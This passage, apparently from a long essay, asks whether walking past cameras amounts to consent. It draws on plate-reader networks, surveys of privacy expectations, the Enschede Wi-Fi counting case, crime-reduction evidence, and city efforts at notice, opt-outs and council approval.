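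Some people now interfere with the cameras instead of trying to avoid them. *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026) describes Brady O'Rourke of Crystal, Minnesota, who walks to a junction near his house a few times a week and holds a sign in front of the plate reader. He objects to paying taxes for cameras "at the end of my block". He could avoid the camera by driving the other way, but that would not help his neighbours, and he thinks nobody should have to live like that.

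### Whether home is a refuge

Advice to stay away from cameras assumes that people have somewhere to go where nobody records them. For most people that place is home, though not, as Waldron would point out, for the homeless. Street cameras still largely don't record people inside their homes, but people are more likely to be recorded at their front doors. A doorbell camera faces outwards, so it may record the family opposite more often than its owner's visitors. Even if that family avoids public space completely, their friends and deliveries still arrive in view of the camera.

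Doorbell cameras are too small to see reliably in street images, so the street-image counts cannot show how many homes these cameras overlook. The law gives neighbours some protection in Europe, where Ryneš had to follow data protection rules when his camera covered the public footpath. In 2021 a county court judge in Oxford ruled against a man whose doorbell and security cameras had recorded a neighbour on her own property and could pick up conversations some distance away. A neighbour in the United States would usually have a weaker claim.

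Most doorbell footage stays with the householder and the company that stores it, so ten doorbell cameras on a street do not form a network. Plate readers, however, are already connecting residential areas to a camera network. In Norfolk, a police executive helped the public housing authority get its own Flock cameras, and Flock told the police that they could see more at no extra cost by telling property managers and homeowners' associations about its products. Wheeler expects cheap home cameras with wider views to come next. He suggests that cameras will be everywhere even in cities that refuse to pay for Flock.

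Staying at home can also show up in the records. The Institute for Justice points out that when a camera does not record a car, the police can rule out the routes that pass it. Steven Keener, a criminologist at Christopher Newport University in Virginia, imagines a parent who drives past a camera to a nursery five days a week but misses the day of a nearby crime. The gap might make the parent a suspect. This example is speculative, but a driver with a regular pattern cannot opt out for a day without leaving a gap that someone could notice.

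### Who gets recorded most

In November 2025 a federal judge made public the locations of 614 plate readers in Hampton Roads. *Surveillance Inequality* (Keener, Finn and Baird, 2026) compared these locations with census data. Majority-Black neighbourhoods had four times as many cameras as majority-white ones, according to WHRO's *Flock cameras in Hampton Roads surveil Black communities more intensely* (2026). High-poverty areas had more than twice as many as low-poverty ones. In Chesapeake and Virginia Beach, the region's two largest cities, almost all the majority-white neighbourhoods had none. Keener said it is almost impossible in some places to go to work or the grocery store without passing a camera.

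The police chief in Newport News told WHRO that his department has limited money and uses crime data and calls for service to decide where cameras go, and that people who live with violence tend to support them. The study is descriptive, so it cannot show whether race would still matter to camera placement among neighbourhoods with the same amount of crime. Some cameras are on main roads, where they record people driving through as well as residents. The chief's reasons explain why the cameras are there, but don't make the cameras easier for a law-abiding resident to avoid.

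Ordinary cameras follow a different pattern. Sheng and colleagues found more of them in neighbourhoods with more non-white residents, even after accounting for land use. A closer analysis by Dahir, Sheng and colleagues, *Surveillance camera prevalence and racial diversity in ten US cities*, found that cameras were most common in racially mixed areas and that mostly Black neighbourhoods had fewer than comparable ones. Camera numbers rose where white residents moved into non-white areas. Dahir and colleagues suspect that the newcomers want cameras to watch their neighbours, but this is a guess, because street images do not show who owns a camera. The results need not conflict with those from Hampton Roads, because police departments and householders choose different places for cameras.

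People differ in how easily they can avoid cameras, as well as in how exposed they are to them. An office worker who can work from home two days a week needs a detour on only three. A care worker like Arrington drives for a living, often taking a client to an appointment, and her employer is unlikely to pay for the extra time. Someone with two jobs may not have six spare minutes between them. The number of detours also depends on where people live, since someone who lives among many cameras needs one for nearly every trip and someone in a neighbourhood without cameras may need none.

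### The vendor's case

Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* (2025) disputes that the company's cameras follow anyone. It says plate readers make isolated observations at fixed points, cover a small fraction of a city's roads, and photograph vehicles without showing who was driving. The company deletes the images after 30 days by default. It compares this with the phone records in *Carpenter*, which held about 12,900 location points from 127 days. The Alabama judge who ruled for the police in November also called each record a "snapshot".

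The comparison is fair but limited. The cameras recorded Schmidt fewer than 500 times over a similar period, though he was among the drivers they recorded most often. A phone would have produced a far more complete record, including the hours he spent indoors. A short storage period also matters, because it prevents records of a commute from accumulating for years.

But Flock also sells software for joining the snapshots together. One feature maps a vehicle's sightings as a "Vehicle Journey", another predicts its route, and a third finds cars that keep appearing in the same places at about the same times. Norfolk had not bought the last two, but one of its officers testified that he had used the sightings to reconstruct a suspect's route and show that the man had lied about which way he drove. Officers can also download records and keep them after the system deletes its own copy. And although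 a photograph may not show the driver, the police can look up the owner and usually make a good guess at who was driving.

The snapshot argument is about how much the records reveal. It does not show that drivers agreed to them, because a person may be unable to refuse even a photograph that reveals very little. Flock makes refusal harder by advising police departments to put cameras on the main routes into and out of a town.

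## Surveys and experiments: what people notice, expect and do

Defenders of the opt-out argument say that people know about the cameras and mostly do not mind them, while critics say that people barely notice the cameras and no longer believe they could avoid them. Researchers have tested these claims with guided walks, laboratory experiments and polls, though many of the samples are small or unusual.

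### What people find when they look

For *Making Smart Things Strange Again* (2023), Butot, Jacobs and colleagues sent 24 people on short walks through Rotterdam and asked them to photograph anything that might collect data for public safety. The participants took 177 pictures of more than fifty kinds of object, including cameras, parking meters and rental scooters, and then discussed them in small groups. They often found more than they had expected. Some could not tell whether a fitting was a lamp or a camera. One participant found a line of cameras, about a hundred metres apart, in the shape and colour of the street lamps, and said they had noticed them only because they were looking.

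The walkers could find cameras, but they could not work out who owned many of them, where the footage went or what it was for. So a person who sees a camera still lacks most of what informed consent requires.

The study's main limit is its sample, which Butot and colleagues recruited through social media, acquaintances and their own students. Of the 24 participants, 21 had been to college. The researchers also told participants to look for sensors, and some began to suspect objects that may have been harmless. People presumably notice fewer cameras on an ordinary day than these walkers did, but the study can't show how many.

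In October 2022, Gwen Shaffer walked nearly 40 Long Beach residents past two privacy notices in four languages, one beside a plate reader in a city car park and the other beside a device that counts pedestrians and cyclists (*Deplatforming The Smart City*, 2023). Some wanted more text and others less, and a few pointed out that people without smartphones can't use a QR code. Most were resigned to the technology, and one called it "almost inevitable". The notices were part of a pilot for an opt-out system that did not exist yet, so the residents were reacting to information without being able to opt out. The findings are also preliminary and come from people who had agreed to spend time discussing privacy.

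In a much larger survey, Pew Research Center (2023) found that 67 per cent of American adults said they understood little or nothing about what companies do with their data, up from 59 per cent in 2019. It also found that 79 per cent felt they had little or no control over what the government does with their data. The questions covered personal data in general, so many respondents were probably thinking of websites and phones rather than street cameras.

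### Showing people the data

If ignorance is the problem, a city could try to explain its sensors better. Todt, Kablo and colleagues (2026) tested a simple way to do this in *The city isn’t uploading me to TikTok*. In November 2024 they built a mock station turnstile in a German laboratory and mounted six sensors around it: a video camera, a thermal camera, a depth camera (which measures distance), a LiDAR scanner (which measures distance with laser light), a radar and a Wi-Fi device. All 172 participants walked through while the researchers pointed out each sensor by name. Half also saw live images from every sensor except the Wi-Fi device, whose data is hard to show as a picture.

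Engineers have identified people with all six kinds of sensor, often from the way they walk, although the radar tests involved at most 95 people. Before the walk, nearly all participants knew a video camera could identify them, but most thought thermal cameras, depth cameras, LiDAR and radar could not.

About 71 per cent of participants thought Wi-Fi could reveal who they were, but they were mostly thinking of what happens when a phone joins a public network. Many of those who were unconcerned said that joining is voluntary. However, a walking body disturbs the radio signals between Wi-Fi devices, and software can recognise a person from the disturbance even if she carries no phone. Declining to join a network therefore does not prevent this kind of sensing. Some of the confusion may come from the questionnaire, which did not say that it meant sensing of this kind.

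Seeing the sensors improved people's understanding a little. Those who had only walked through became more likely to believe that the thermal and depth cameras could identify them. The live images made people more aware of what a thermal camera can reveal, but less likely to believe that radar can estimate a person's age and gender, which it can. Among those who saw the images, average concern about radar fell from 1.65 to 1.33 on a five-point scale, and the share who did not know whether radar worried them fell from 12 to 2 per cent. A radar image is a scatter of coloured points, which some participants took to mean that the sensor had recorded very little about them.

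The display was accurate, but it left people more confident and less correct, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that better notices will produce informed consent. A city that showed a radar feed on a public screen would be open about its data, but passers-by might agree to the sensor because they had misread the picture. They would need to know what software can extract from the points, which is harder to explain on a sign.

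The participants were 23 years old on average, and 78 per cent had a background in IT, so the general public probably understands less. They also had more help than people would have on a street, because they had read an information sheet that named the sensors, and the sensors were all in plain view in one place.

Participants who did not mind video cameras gave reasons that matter for consent. About half mentioned safety, and about half said they were used to being filmed. The participant whose remark gave the study its title expected officials to look at the footage only after a crime or something similar. This participant accepted one use of the footage, as the football fan accepted appearing in a crowd shot.

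### How intrusive street cameras seem

American courts ask whether society accepts an expectation of privacy as reasonable, and researchers have surveyed people on this since the 1990s. In 1993 Christopher Slobogin and Joseph Schumacher asked 217 people to rate fifty police methods from 1 (not intrusive) to 100 (very intrusive), assuming that the person searched had done nothing wrong. Participants rated a body cavity search the most intrusive and a search of a public park the least. All but 25 of the participants were students, some of them in Australia, and none of the methods involved a camera.

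Slobogin's *Public Privacy* (2002) filled that gap with a survey of 190 people called for jury duty in Gainesville, Florida. Some of their average ratings are below.

| Police method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Cameras at national monuments | 20 |
| Stopping drivers at a roadblock for 15 seconds | 35 |
| Hidden cameras along a street | 42 |
| An officer noticeably following someone on foot | 50 |
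| Visible cameras along a street, with tapes destroyed after 96 hours | 53 |
| A beeper on a car for three days | 63 |
| Patting someone down for weapons | 68 |
| Visible cameras along a street, with tapes kept | Between 70 and 75 |
| Searching a bedroom | 76 |

The jurors saw street cameras as more intrusive than a roadblock and about as intrusive as being followed by an officer. The Supreme Court treats a roadblock as a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, but it does not treat being followed as one. The jurors also rated the beeper as more intrusive than being followed by an officer, although the Court reasoned in *Knotts* that the two were equivalent.

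The jurors' rating of street cameras depended most on what happened to the tapes. Keeping them raised the rating by about 20 points, almost to the level of a bedroom search. But the question also said that the police could release the tapes to other agencies and the media, so it is impossible to tell whether the jurors objected to the storage or the sharing. Aggregation would explain an objection to storage, and Nissenbaum's theory of information leaving its setting would explain an objection to sharing.

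Jurors also rated visible cameras as more intrusive than hidden ones. Slobogin suggested that knowing about a camera makes people feel more watched. If so, a sign could make the recording fairer but also less pleasant. The evidence for this is thin, because each version of the survey went to only some of the jurors and the margins of error for the two ratings overlap. The study is also small, was done in one Florida town and predates searchable plate-reader networks.

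### Whether people care how long the tracking lasts

Strahilevitz and Kugler (2016), in *Actual Expectations of Privacy, Fourth Amendment Doctrine, and the Mosaic Theory*, tested the idea behind the mosaic theory by asking a large representative sample of American adults about police tracking of different lengths. The length made little difference to most people. Those who objected to a month of tracking usually objected to a day of it too, and many others objected to neither.

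This result counts against the theory as an account of what the public thinks, though it fits the ruling in *Chatrie* that two hours of location data was enough for a search. It also suggests that ordinary opinion is closer to Orin Kerr's all-or-nothing choice than to the Oklahoma judge's concern with an "extended period". It does not undermine the philosophical argument about aggregation, because respondents may have seen the first day and the thirtieth as alike only because they had not worked out how much a month of records reveals.

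Another survey had a different result. According to CPO Magazine, a trade publication on data protection, respondents became less willing to accept location tracking the longer it lasted. They were least willing to give their location to license plate recognition systems and to Fitbit, the maker of fitness trackers. The two surveys asked different questions. A person can think that an hour of tracking already violates her privacy and that a month is worse. A question about degrees of acceptance will detect this, but a question about violation may not.

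Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Attitudes About Privacy, Security and Surveillance* (2015) reported that 63 per cent of respondents said it was important to them to be able to go around in public without always being identified. Fewer people felt strongly about this than about controlling who gets information about them.

### What a survey can tell a judge

In *The Role of Empirical Scholarship in Fourth Amendment Privacy Jurisprudence* (2025), Scott-Hayward, Fradella and Eastwood found thirteen studies that had measured expectations of privacy by the end of 2023. They conclude that in most cases the public expects more privacy than the courts recognise. Two of the three wrote some of these studies, but several research teams using different methods found the same pattern.

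By March 2024, judges had cited the thirteen studies only 13 times in total, while legal scholars had cited them at least 546 times. Lawyers brought up the research during oral argument in *Carpenter*, but the majority opinion cited none of it. Some judges distrust such evidence in general. In a 2017 case about electoral districts, for example, Chief Justice Roberts called the statistics "sociological gobbledygook".

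A better reason for caution is the ambiguity in the *Katz* test that Justice Gorsuch complained about. A driver may predict that the police will log her plate and still think they have no business doing it. The intrusiveness ratings are closer to the second attitude, since the jurors judged how bad each method was, not how likely it was.

When a judge writes that society does not regard being tracked on the road as a loss of privacy, a good survey can show that this is false, because it is a claim about what people think. But a survey cannot show that people's views are justified. They may rate a method as intrusive without considering how many crimes it solves, or be unconcerned about one because they don't understand the sensor, as the radar group was. A court that takes "reasonable" to mean "justified" would therefore need an argument for the public's view as well as survey evidence of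 it.

Surveys offer some evidence on the fear that people's expectations of privacy simply follow whatever the authorities do. Kugler and Strahilevitz, in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity*, tracked opinion around a 2014 Supreme Court ruling that protected the contents of phones. Expectations moved slightly after the decision and returned to their old level within months. But this was a single ruling, which many people will not have heard of, and twenty years of living among cameras could have a larger effect. Some of the Karlsruhe participants said they had simply got used to the cameras.

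### People who approve of cameras

Polls usually find that people support cameras when they ask about support instead of intrusiveness. Slobogin cited British polls from the 1990s in which well over 60 per cent were in favour. One critic noted that interviewers in those polls had often praised cameras before asking the question. A 1992 Home Office survey also found support, but 72 per cent agreed that the wrong people could easily abuse the cameras.

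People are more divided over facial recognition. In a Pew survey of about 10,000 American adults in late 2021, 46 per cent thought widespread police use would be good for society, 27 per cent thought it would be bad, and the rest were unsure. In a 2019 survey of about 1,100 Londoners for the London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent advisory body, 57 per cent considered police use acceptable, and 83 per cent did when asked about serious crime. In 2025 the Metropolitan Police cited a poll in which about 85 per cent of Londoners supported using it to find serious and violent offenders, people wanted by the courts and people at risk. The poll is weaker evidence of support for using it to find people wanted for theft, who are also on the force's watchlists.

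This evidence supports the defenders and helps a case based on collective authorisation. A council that installs cameras is often doing what most residents want, and critics who describe the public as uniformly opposed are wrong. But as Simmons argued, approving of something is different from consenting to it, and some polls show that people see the difference themselves. When the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, surveyed about 4,100 adults in 2019, 70 per cent thought the police should be allowed to use facial recognition in criminal investigations, and 46 per cent thought the public should be able to consent to the technology or opt out of it, so some people must have held both views.

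An operator could not use the polls as individual consent, because polls are anonymous and the operator cannot tell which people on the street approve of cameras.

### Whether cameras change where people go

If people who dislike cameras were free to stay away, some of them would probably do so. Few of the Rotterdam walkers had changed their behaviour. Some avoided public Wi-Fi or shared scooters, and a few became more careful or tried to blend in when they noticed a camera. A few others, mostly young women, sometimes chose streets with cameras because they felt safer there. Many thought it was hardly possible to avoid surveillance altogether. One said that an employer would not accept a worker who refused to carry a smartphone.

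More people say they would stay away than researchers have observed doing so. In the London survey of 2019, 38 per cent of those aged 16 to 24 said they would avoid an event monitored with facial recognition, but they were predicting their own behaviour and had probably never faced the choice. Silkie Carlo did face it and missed the coronation protest, but she runs a campaign against the cameras, so her case shows only that avoidance happens.

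Better measurements of chilling effects, in which people give up lawful activities because they fear being watched, come from the internet. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by about 20 per cent after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the American government in June 2013. The figures are totals for all readers, so they cannot show who stopped reading or why. Avoiding a street can also have more serious consequences than skipping an article, such as missing a shift at work.

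For public places, researchers have relied mostly on interviews. In 2013 a group at the City University of New York's law school published *Mapping Muslims*, which drew on 57 interviews about the New York police's monitoring of Muslim communities. Interviewees described going to the mosque less, or watching what they said there. The police had used informants as well as cameras, and fear of informants may have affected people more than the cameras did. The interviewees were not a representative sample.

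This makes it hard to learn anything from most people walking past cameras. They might not mind, they might not have noticed, or they might mind but have to get to work anyway. Under the stay-away defence, all three groups count as consenting. The Rotterdam discussions and the Long Beach comments suggest that the third group is not small, though its size can't be estimated from either study.

### What staying away costs

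Recent immigration enforcement in the United States gives a rough idea of what people lose when they withdraw from public life. People withdrew because of raids and the threat of arrest, not cameras alone, and no study has isolated any effect of cameras. Surveillance played some part in enforcement. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local police had searched Flock's license-plate-reader network on behalf of immigration officers. But parents who kept their children at home were probably worried about agents at the school gate.

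Thomas Dee, an economist at Stanford, studied attendance in five school districts in California's Central Valley with a total of more than 100,000 pupils. After Border Patrol raids in the area in January 2025, daily absences were 22 per cent higher than earlier years would have predicted, and the youngest children missed the most school. School records do not include the reason for each absence or a family's immigration status, so Dee inferred the effect of the raids from their timing. In January 2026, during a large federal operation in Minneapolis, the city's schools offered remote lessons to families who were afraid to come in.

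Work and health care suffered too. Researchers at the University of California, Merced, used the federal government's monthly household survey to compare May 2025 with the week in June when large raids began in Los Angeles. The number of Californians who reported private-sector work fell by 3.1 per cent. One month's change in a sample survey is noisy, and some people lost shifts because their workplace had closed. In surveys that year by KFF, a health policy organisation, some immigrants said they had avoided medical care for fear of drawing attention to themselves or their families. Those who were probably in the country without legal status were far more likely to say so.

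Missing a week of school or leaving an illness untreated is well above Colburn's threshold, and these harms fell on the people least able to bear them. The figures also show that people rarely accept such harms. Absences rose by 22 per cent from a low base, so the great majority of children in those districts were still in school on a typical day, even though some of their parents feared arrest on the way there. A camera on the same road is a much smaller threat, so families who went out despite the raids would be very unlikely to stay at home to avoid it.

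## Cities that tried notice, opt-outs and public approval

If walking past a camera isn't consent, cities need some other justification for their sensors. Critics and officials have drawn four conclusions:

- Stop the sensing.
- Drop consent as the test, and ask whether the sensing is necessary and proportionate.
- Replace each person's consent with collective authorisation, such as a council vote.
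- Collect so little about anyone that the city doesn't need their consent.

Cities have tried all four alternatives to individual consent. A few have also tried to make individual consent work by telling people about the sensors and letting them refuse. If that worked, cities would need the alternatives much less.

### Labels and an app in Long Beach

Long Beach, the Californian port city where Gwen Shaffer leads her walks, has tried harder than most cities. In 2021 it adopted privacy guidelines that, according to the trade magazine Cities Today, commit it to working towards letting people opt out of data collection that a service does not require. Much of the city's data collection could fall outside that opt-out, because a parking system needs to know which car has paid, and the police would say that a plate reader has to read every plate.

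Since 2019, the project's researchers have run focus groups with 82 residents and surveyed more than 450. They then worked with city staff and vendors to list the city's devices and design privacy labels for 24 technologies (Moncayo, Sadeh and Shaffer, 2026, *Designing for Civic Trust*). In March 2024, they put labels in English and either Spanish or Khmer beside dozens of devices in three districts and asked 77 residents to try them.

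Moncayo and colleagues concluded that the labels and the website behind them "fail to shift power to residents". One tester wanted to get on a hired bike without reading about it, and others said they would never scan the QR code. Some wanted a way to opt out, which the labels did not offer. One pointed out that the airport lets travellers decline facial recognition, and asked where the city's equivalent was. Simmons would have understood the complaint, because a label announces that a device is collecting data without asking the reader to agree or refuse.

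The team is now trying to give residents a way to opt out. Norman Sadeh's group at Carnegie Mellon University had already built an app that shows which sensors are nearby. Shaffer told Anderson that she wants residents to be able to use it to make a parking company, for example, delete their data and stop collecting it. The app could eventually send such requests automatically for every garage a person visits. That would remove one of the burdens on the hospital worker, who had to object to the plate readers again every morning.

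In 2024, the researchers were still looking for money and expected the app to allow opting out only "in some instances", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How much does your city know about you?*. By June 2026 they were signing up city staff and the first companies, starting with parking garages, scooter hire and smart water meters, but had not yet tested the app with residents. The app works only with companies that agree to accept its requests, and they can still demand proof of residence or a plate number. The California privacy law that gives residents these rights covers only for-profit companies, so for sensors that the city runs itself, residents would depend on the city's own policy.

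Amsterdam has concentrated on notice. Since December 2021 it has required companies and public bodies to report the sensors they put in public space, which it shows on an online map. Householders with doorbell cameras are exempt. By 2023 Sadeh's app listed more than 1,300 of the city's sensors. A register like this makes sensors easier to avoid. Drivers in Norfolk had no such help because their city refused to publish its camera locations. But a register doesn't let people withdraw their data, and someone who lives beside a listed camera learns only that it is there.

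### Why an opt-out list has to recognise people

Wi-Fi counters have offered opt-outs for longer than other city sensors. A phone with its Wi-Fi on regularly sends out a signal to find networks, and the signal can carry the phone's MAC address, a number the manufacturer builds into each device. A sensor that picks up the number can detect when the same phone returns, so the operator can invite people to submit their number and promise to exclude it from the data.

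Few people have used the opt-outs they were offered. Nomi, an American company that tracked phones in shops, collected data from about nine million devices in the first nine months of 2013. The Federal Trade Commission took action against it because it had promised an opt-out in the shops but offered one only on its website. Joshua Wright, a commissioner who dissented from the 2015 settlement, noted that 146 of the privacy page's 3,840 visitors had opted out. He took this as evidence that the opt-out worked for people who cared, but hardly any of the shoppers had seen the page, and they had little reason to look up a company they had never heard of.

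The best-documented opt-out list comes from Enschede, a Dutch city near the German border. In September 2017 the city began counting visitors with Wi-Fi sensors, and a contractor ran eleven of them in shops around the centre. Anyone who objected could enter their phone's MAC address on the contractor's website. The Dutch data protection regulator examined the software and reported in *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021) that the sensors still captured the listed phones. Their records were kept until a quarter past midnight, when a filter removed them from the previous day's data.

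The contractor could perhaps have run the filter sooner, but a sensor has to identify a particular phone before it can exclude it, just as the council's camera would have to recognise Ruth in order to leave her out. The list is also a new database of people who did not want their data collected.

Protecting everyone else's privacy can leave an operator holding more data about people who opt out than about anyone else. Operators often replace each phone's MAC address with a scrambled code, and if the code changes every day, nobody can link Tuesday's visit to Monday's. But an opt-out list of Monday's codes then matches nothing on Tuesday. To honour the opt-outs, the operator has to keep the objectors' original addresses and scramble them again each day.

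Phone makers have provided a better kind of opt-out. Many phones now send out made-up addresses that change, and Enschede's contractor left these out of its counts. Switching off the Wi-Fi works too. In both cases the opt-out happens on the phone, so the operator does not need to know who opted out. People cannot opt out this way from systems that recognise licence plates or faces.

Enschede also promised on its website that the system would recognise the phones of people who lived near a sensor and exclude them every day from then on. In fact, the filter started afresh each night and removed a phone only if the same sensor had detected it coming or going both between five and seven in the morning and between ten and midnight. Somebody who stayed at home all day remained in the data. Residents, whom the sensors recorded most, were relying on an incorrect description of the software.

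### Necessity in Enschede

In March 2021 the regulator fined the city €600,000. Nobody had consented to the counting, and the city did not claim otherwise. It argued that it was carrying out its public duties, had a legitimate interest in knowing how many people came to the centre, and had used signs to inform everyone about the sensors.

The regulator replied that the law the city cited, which makes the municipal executive responsible for the town's day-to-day running, was far too vague for citizens to know from it that somebody might log their phones. It also thought the sensing was unnecessary. The city wanted to know whether its spending on the centre was attracting visitors, and it admitted that it only needed to measure how busy each spot was. An infrared beam can count passers-by without collecting anything from their phones. The contractor kept about six months of records, and the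 regulator could see patterns in them that might reveal someone's home, workplace or visits to a clinic. The city objected that a beam counts the same person twice, and that a human counter sees people's faces. The regulator thought statistical correction could deal with the double counting.

This argument has a clear advantage over the one about consent, because it doesn't depend on whether a shopper read the sign, could have taken another street or knew how to turn off her Wi-Fi. The city had to explain why it needed the data, and the regulator could check whether cheaper, less intrusive methods would have met that need.

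"We do not follow, we only count," a city spokesperson told Wray (2021), and the regulator accepted that Enschede had not meant to track people and found no sign that it had. In February 2024 a district court annulled the fine. According to the Dutch IT publication Computable, the regulator had argued that the shortened, scrambled codes were personal data because somebody from the city or its supplier could stand in the street early in the morning and spot the one person near a sensor. The court thought the regulator had not properly investigated whether that would work. On appeal, the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for such cases, agreed with the district court, as reported in Gemeente.nu's *Raad van State* (July 2026).

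The annulment therefore did not depend on whether the counting was necessary. The GDPR does not apply to data that are not personal, so a city collecting such data needs no legal basis, signs or opt-out list. The courts were entitled to make the regulator prove its case before it punished anyone. But the ruling leaves a gap, because a few times and places can single out most people even in records without names. Enschede could have avoided most of the dispute by making it impossible to link one day's records to the next day's.

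### What cameras and plate readers do about crime

The case for necessity is much stronger when the purpose is to prevent crime, and the evidence gives it some support. In 2019 the criminologists Eric Piza, Brandon Welsh, David Farrington and Amanda Thomas combined 76 evaluations of CCTV from forty years of research. Most compared how crime changed in an area with cameras and in a similar area without them. On average, crime in the areas with cameras was about 13 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been.

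The effect varied widely between places. Cameras cut crime by about 37 per cent in car parks and 12 per cent in residential areas, but the reviewers found no significant effect in city and town centres or on violent crime. Schemes in which somebody watched the screens did better than those that only recorded. The review is a good reason to put cameras in a car park, but a much weaker one for filming a high street and keeping the footage for a year.

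Cameras can also help to solve crimes they didn't prevent. Matthew Ashby, a crime researcher, studied about 250,000 offences that the British Transport Police recorded on the railways between 2011 and 2015. Investigators had footage in 45 per cent of cases and found it useful in 29 per cent of all cases. They were more likely to solve most kinds of crime when they had useful footage. Railways have an unusually large number of cameras, so the figures would probably be lower on an ordinary street.

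In 2011, Cynthia Lum and colleagues published one of the few randomised trials of plate readers. They randomly divided 30 crime hot spots in two neighbouring areas of northern Virginia into two groups, and officers patrolled one group with plate readers. Neither car theft nor crime in general fell by a detectable amount. The patrols were few, and the readers were in police cars, so the trial provides little evidence about networks of fixed cameras that detectives search after a crime.

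Flock said in 2024, citing a study by two of its own employees, that its technology helps to solve about 10 per cent of reported crime in the United States. The figure counts cases in which the police used the system, including some they would have solved without it. Detectives do find stolen cars and suspects with plate readers, but nobody has measured well how often they would have failed without them.

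Under a necessity test, the city must also consider other ways of getting the same benefit. In 2016, Aaron Chalfin and colleagues put temporary lighting towers in randomly selected public housing developments in New York, and estimated that serious outdoor crime at night fell by about 36 per cent. That is a larger effect than the average for cameras, but it applies to some of the city's more dangerous housing at night, and lights cannot identify offenders.

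The test also has to apply to each feature of a network separately. Checking plates against a list of stolen cars may be justified even if keeping a month's record of everyone else is not. New Hampshire's law makes this distinction by requiring police to delete a plate reading within three minutes unless it leads to an arrest or citation, or matches a car they are looking for. Police can still catch a stolen car as it passes, but they cannot look up where an innocent driver went the month before. Defenders of longer storage have to show how many crimes the extra weeks solve, and the research on cameras does not show this because it rarely tested storage.

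### Cities that switched sensors off

Stopping the sensing is the only one of the four conclusions under which the system records no one who objects. But it also takes the cameras away from residents who want them, and it usually leaves private cameras in place.

In 2016 San Diego agreed to replace thousands of streetlights with models that would save energy and gather data on traffic and parking. The lights contained cameras, and the police began using the footage in 2018, before most residents knew it existed. After protests, the mayor ordered the cameras off in September 2020.

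Many more American cities have since ended contracts for Flock's plate readers. In July 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union counted more than 55 localities that had done so in the past year (Curl, 2026, *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide*). *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (TechSpot, 2026) gives a total of 214 cities and counties from 2021 to the end of August 2026, including 90 in August alone. That total comes from Secure Justice, an Oakland group that campaigns against surveillance. It is a small share of Flock's customers, since thousands of police agencies search the company's database.

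Curl's main explanation is concern that federal immigration officials get access to the data. Councils that accepted plate readers for finding stolen cars did not want to help with deportations. Their objection resembles Nissenbaum's complaint about information leaving its original setting, and it has influenced more cities than the argument about consent has.

Ending a contract with Flock may not end the surveillance, because other companies also sell plate readers. Centers (2026) makes this point in *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay*, but also describes how Tempe, Arizona, switched off all 33 of its readers in late August and said it would not hire another company. Drivers there no longer need to take a detour or file an opt-out form to stay out of the city's own database, but towns that have kept their cameras can still record them when they drive through.

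### Public approval

Most cities that keep their sensors rely on some form of collective authorisation, if only a council's vote on the budget. How much such a vote authorises depends on what the councillors knew. San Diego's council approved the streetlights in 2016 as a lighting and traffic project, so its vote did not authorise police use of their video.

San Diego adopted an ordinance on surveillance technology in 2022. City departments must explain publicly what each system does and how they will use it. A volunteer privacy board reviews each proposal before the council votes. In the first big test, in 2023, the police asked for 500 streetlight cameras combined with plate readers. The board advised the council to reject them, but the council approved them.

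The ordinance partly succeeded. Residents learned what the police wanted before the cameras went up, could argue against it, and know which councillors voted for it. None of this happened with the first streetlights. But the ordinance did not make approval any harder for a council that wanted the cameras.

In 2017, Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, began planning a sensor-filled district on Toronto's waterfront with a public agency. It proposed that an independent "urban data trust" approve data collection in public spaces, because nobody could ask every passer-by for consent. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario who was advising the project, resigned in 2018 because other companies would not have to remove identifying details when they collected data. In 2019, Sidewalk Labs agreed to drop the trust and leave the data under existing privacy law.

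Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project in May 2020, blaming the economic uncertainty of the pandemic. Cavicchioli and colleagues list it among projects that failed "amid privacy concerns". There were privacy concerns at the time, but nobody can say how far they caused the failure. Residents would not have elected the trust, so it would have had a weaker claim to speak for them than San Diego's council. The project's staff began the design standard that Long Beach later used for its privacy labels.

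Votes can also loosen the rules. In 2019 San Francisco banned city agencies from using facial recognition and required them to get legislators' approval for new surveillance tools. In March 2024 voters passed a measure that lets the police try out new surveillance technology for up to a year before seeking approval. Officials do not always accept a refusal. In May 2025 Denver's council unanimously rejected an extension of the city's Flock contract, but the mayor kept the cameras running under extensions that did not need the council's approval.

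### What a vote does for dissenters and visitors

A majority vote gives a dissenter a reason to put up with the result, though it cannot turn her refusal into consent. She had the same say as everyone else, she can campaign to reverse the decision, and the alternative would be to let one resident veto what most of the others want. People accept speed limits and taxes they voted against for roughly these reasons. Unlike an opt-out list, a public decision also gives her a chance to get the cameras switched off for everybody, as opponents have done in 214 cities and counties.

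These reasons depend on the majority bearing the same burden as the minority. If councillors and their voters drive past the plate readers every day, their approval is some evidence that the burden is bearable. But in Hampton Roads the cameras are concentrated in majority-Black neighbourhoods, and voters who rarely pass one can approve a network that barely affects them. Their vote is much weaker evidence of what a fair-minded person would accept.

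Visitors have no vote, but this is not always a problem. A tourist has to obey the local speed limit and can't reasonably complain that nobody consulted her, because residents made the rule for themselves and it applies to her as it does to any other driver. The same could be said of a few cameras spread evenly over a city. It is harder to say of Norfolk's cameras, which recorded Crystal Arrington for months although she lives in Portsmouth and could not vote for Norfolk's council.

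A state legislature can solve part of this problem because people in both cities elect it. Virginia's law on plate readers protects Arrington in a way that no vote in Norfolk could. By the same reasoning, a town in Illinois could not authorise a search by officers in Texas on behalf of everyone whose car it had recorded. A national database would need national approval, but local councils have been building this one through separate contracts.

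Stahl's limit on what a majority may approve applies here too. A ballot would be a sensible way to decide on cameras in car parks, but a poor way to decide whether the police may keep a list of who attends demonstrations.

### Collecting too little to need consent

Cavicchioli and colleagues propose CityOS, a system that would give their imagined city pedestrian warnings, traffic counts and a map of movements without keeping a record of where anyone went. A small computer at each junction controls the cameras there. It can run other companies' software, but only inside sealed compartments, and each of the three services gets a different kind of access.

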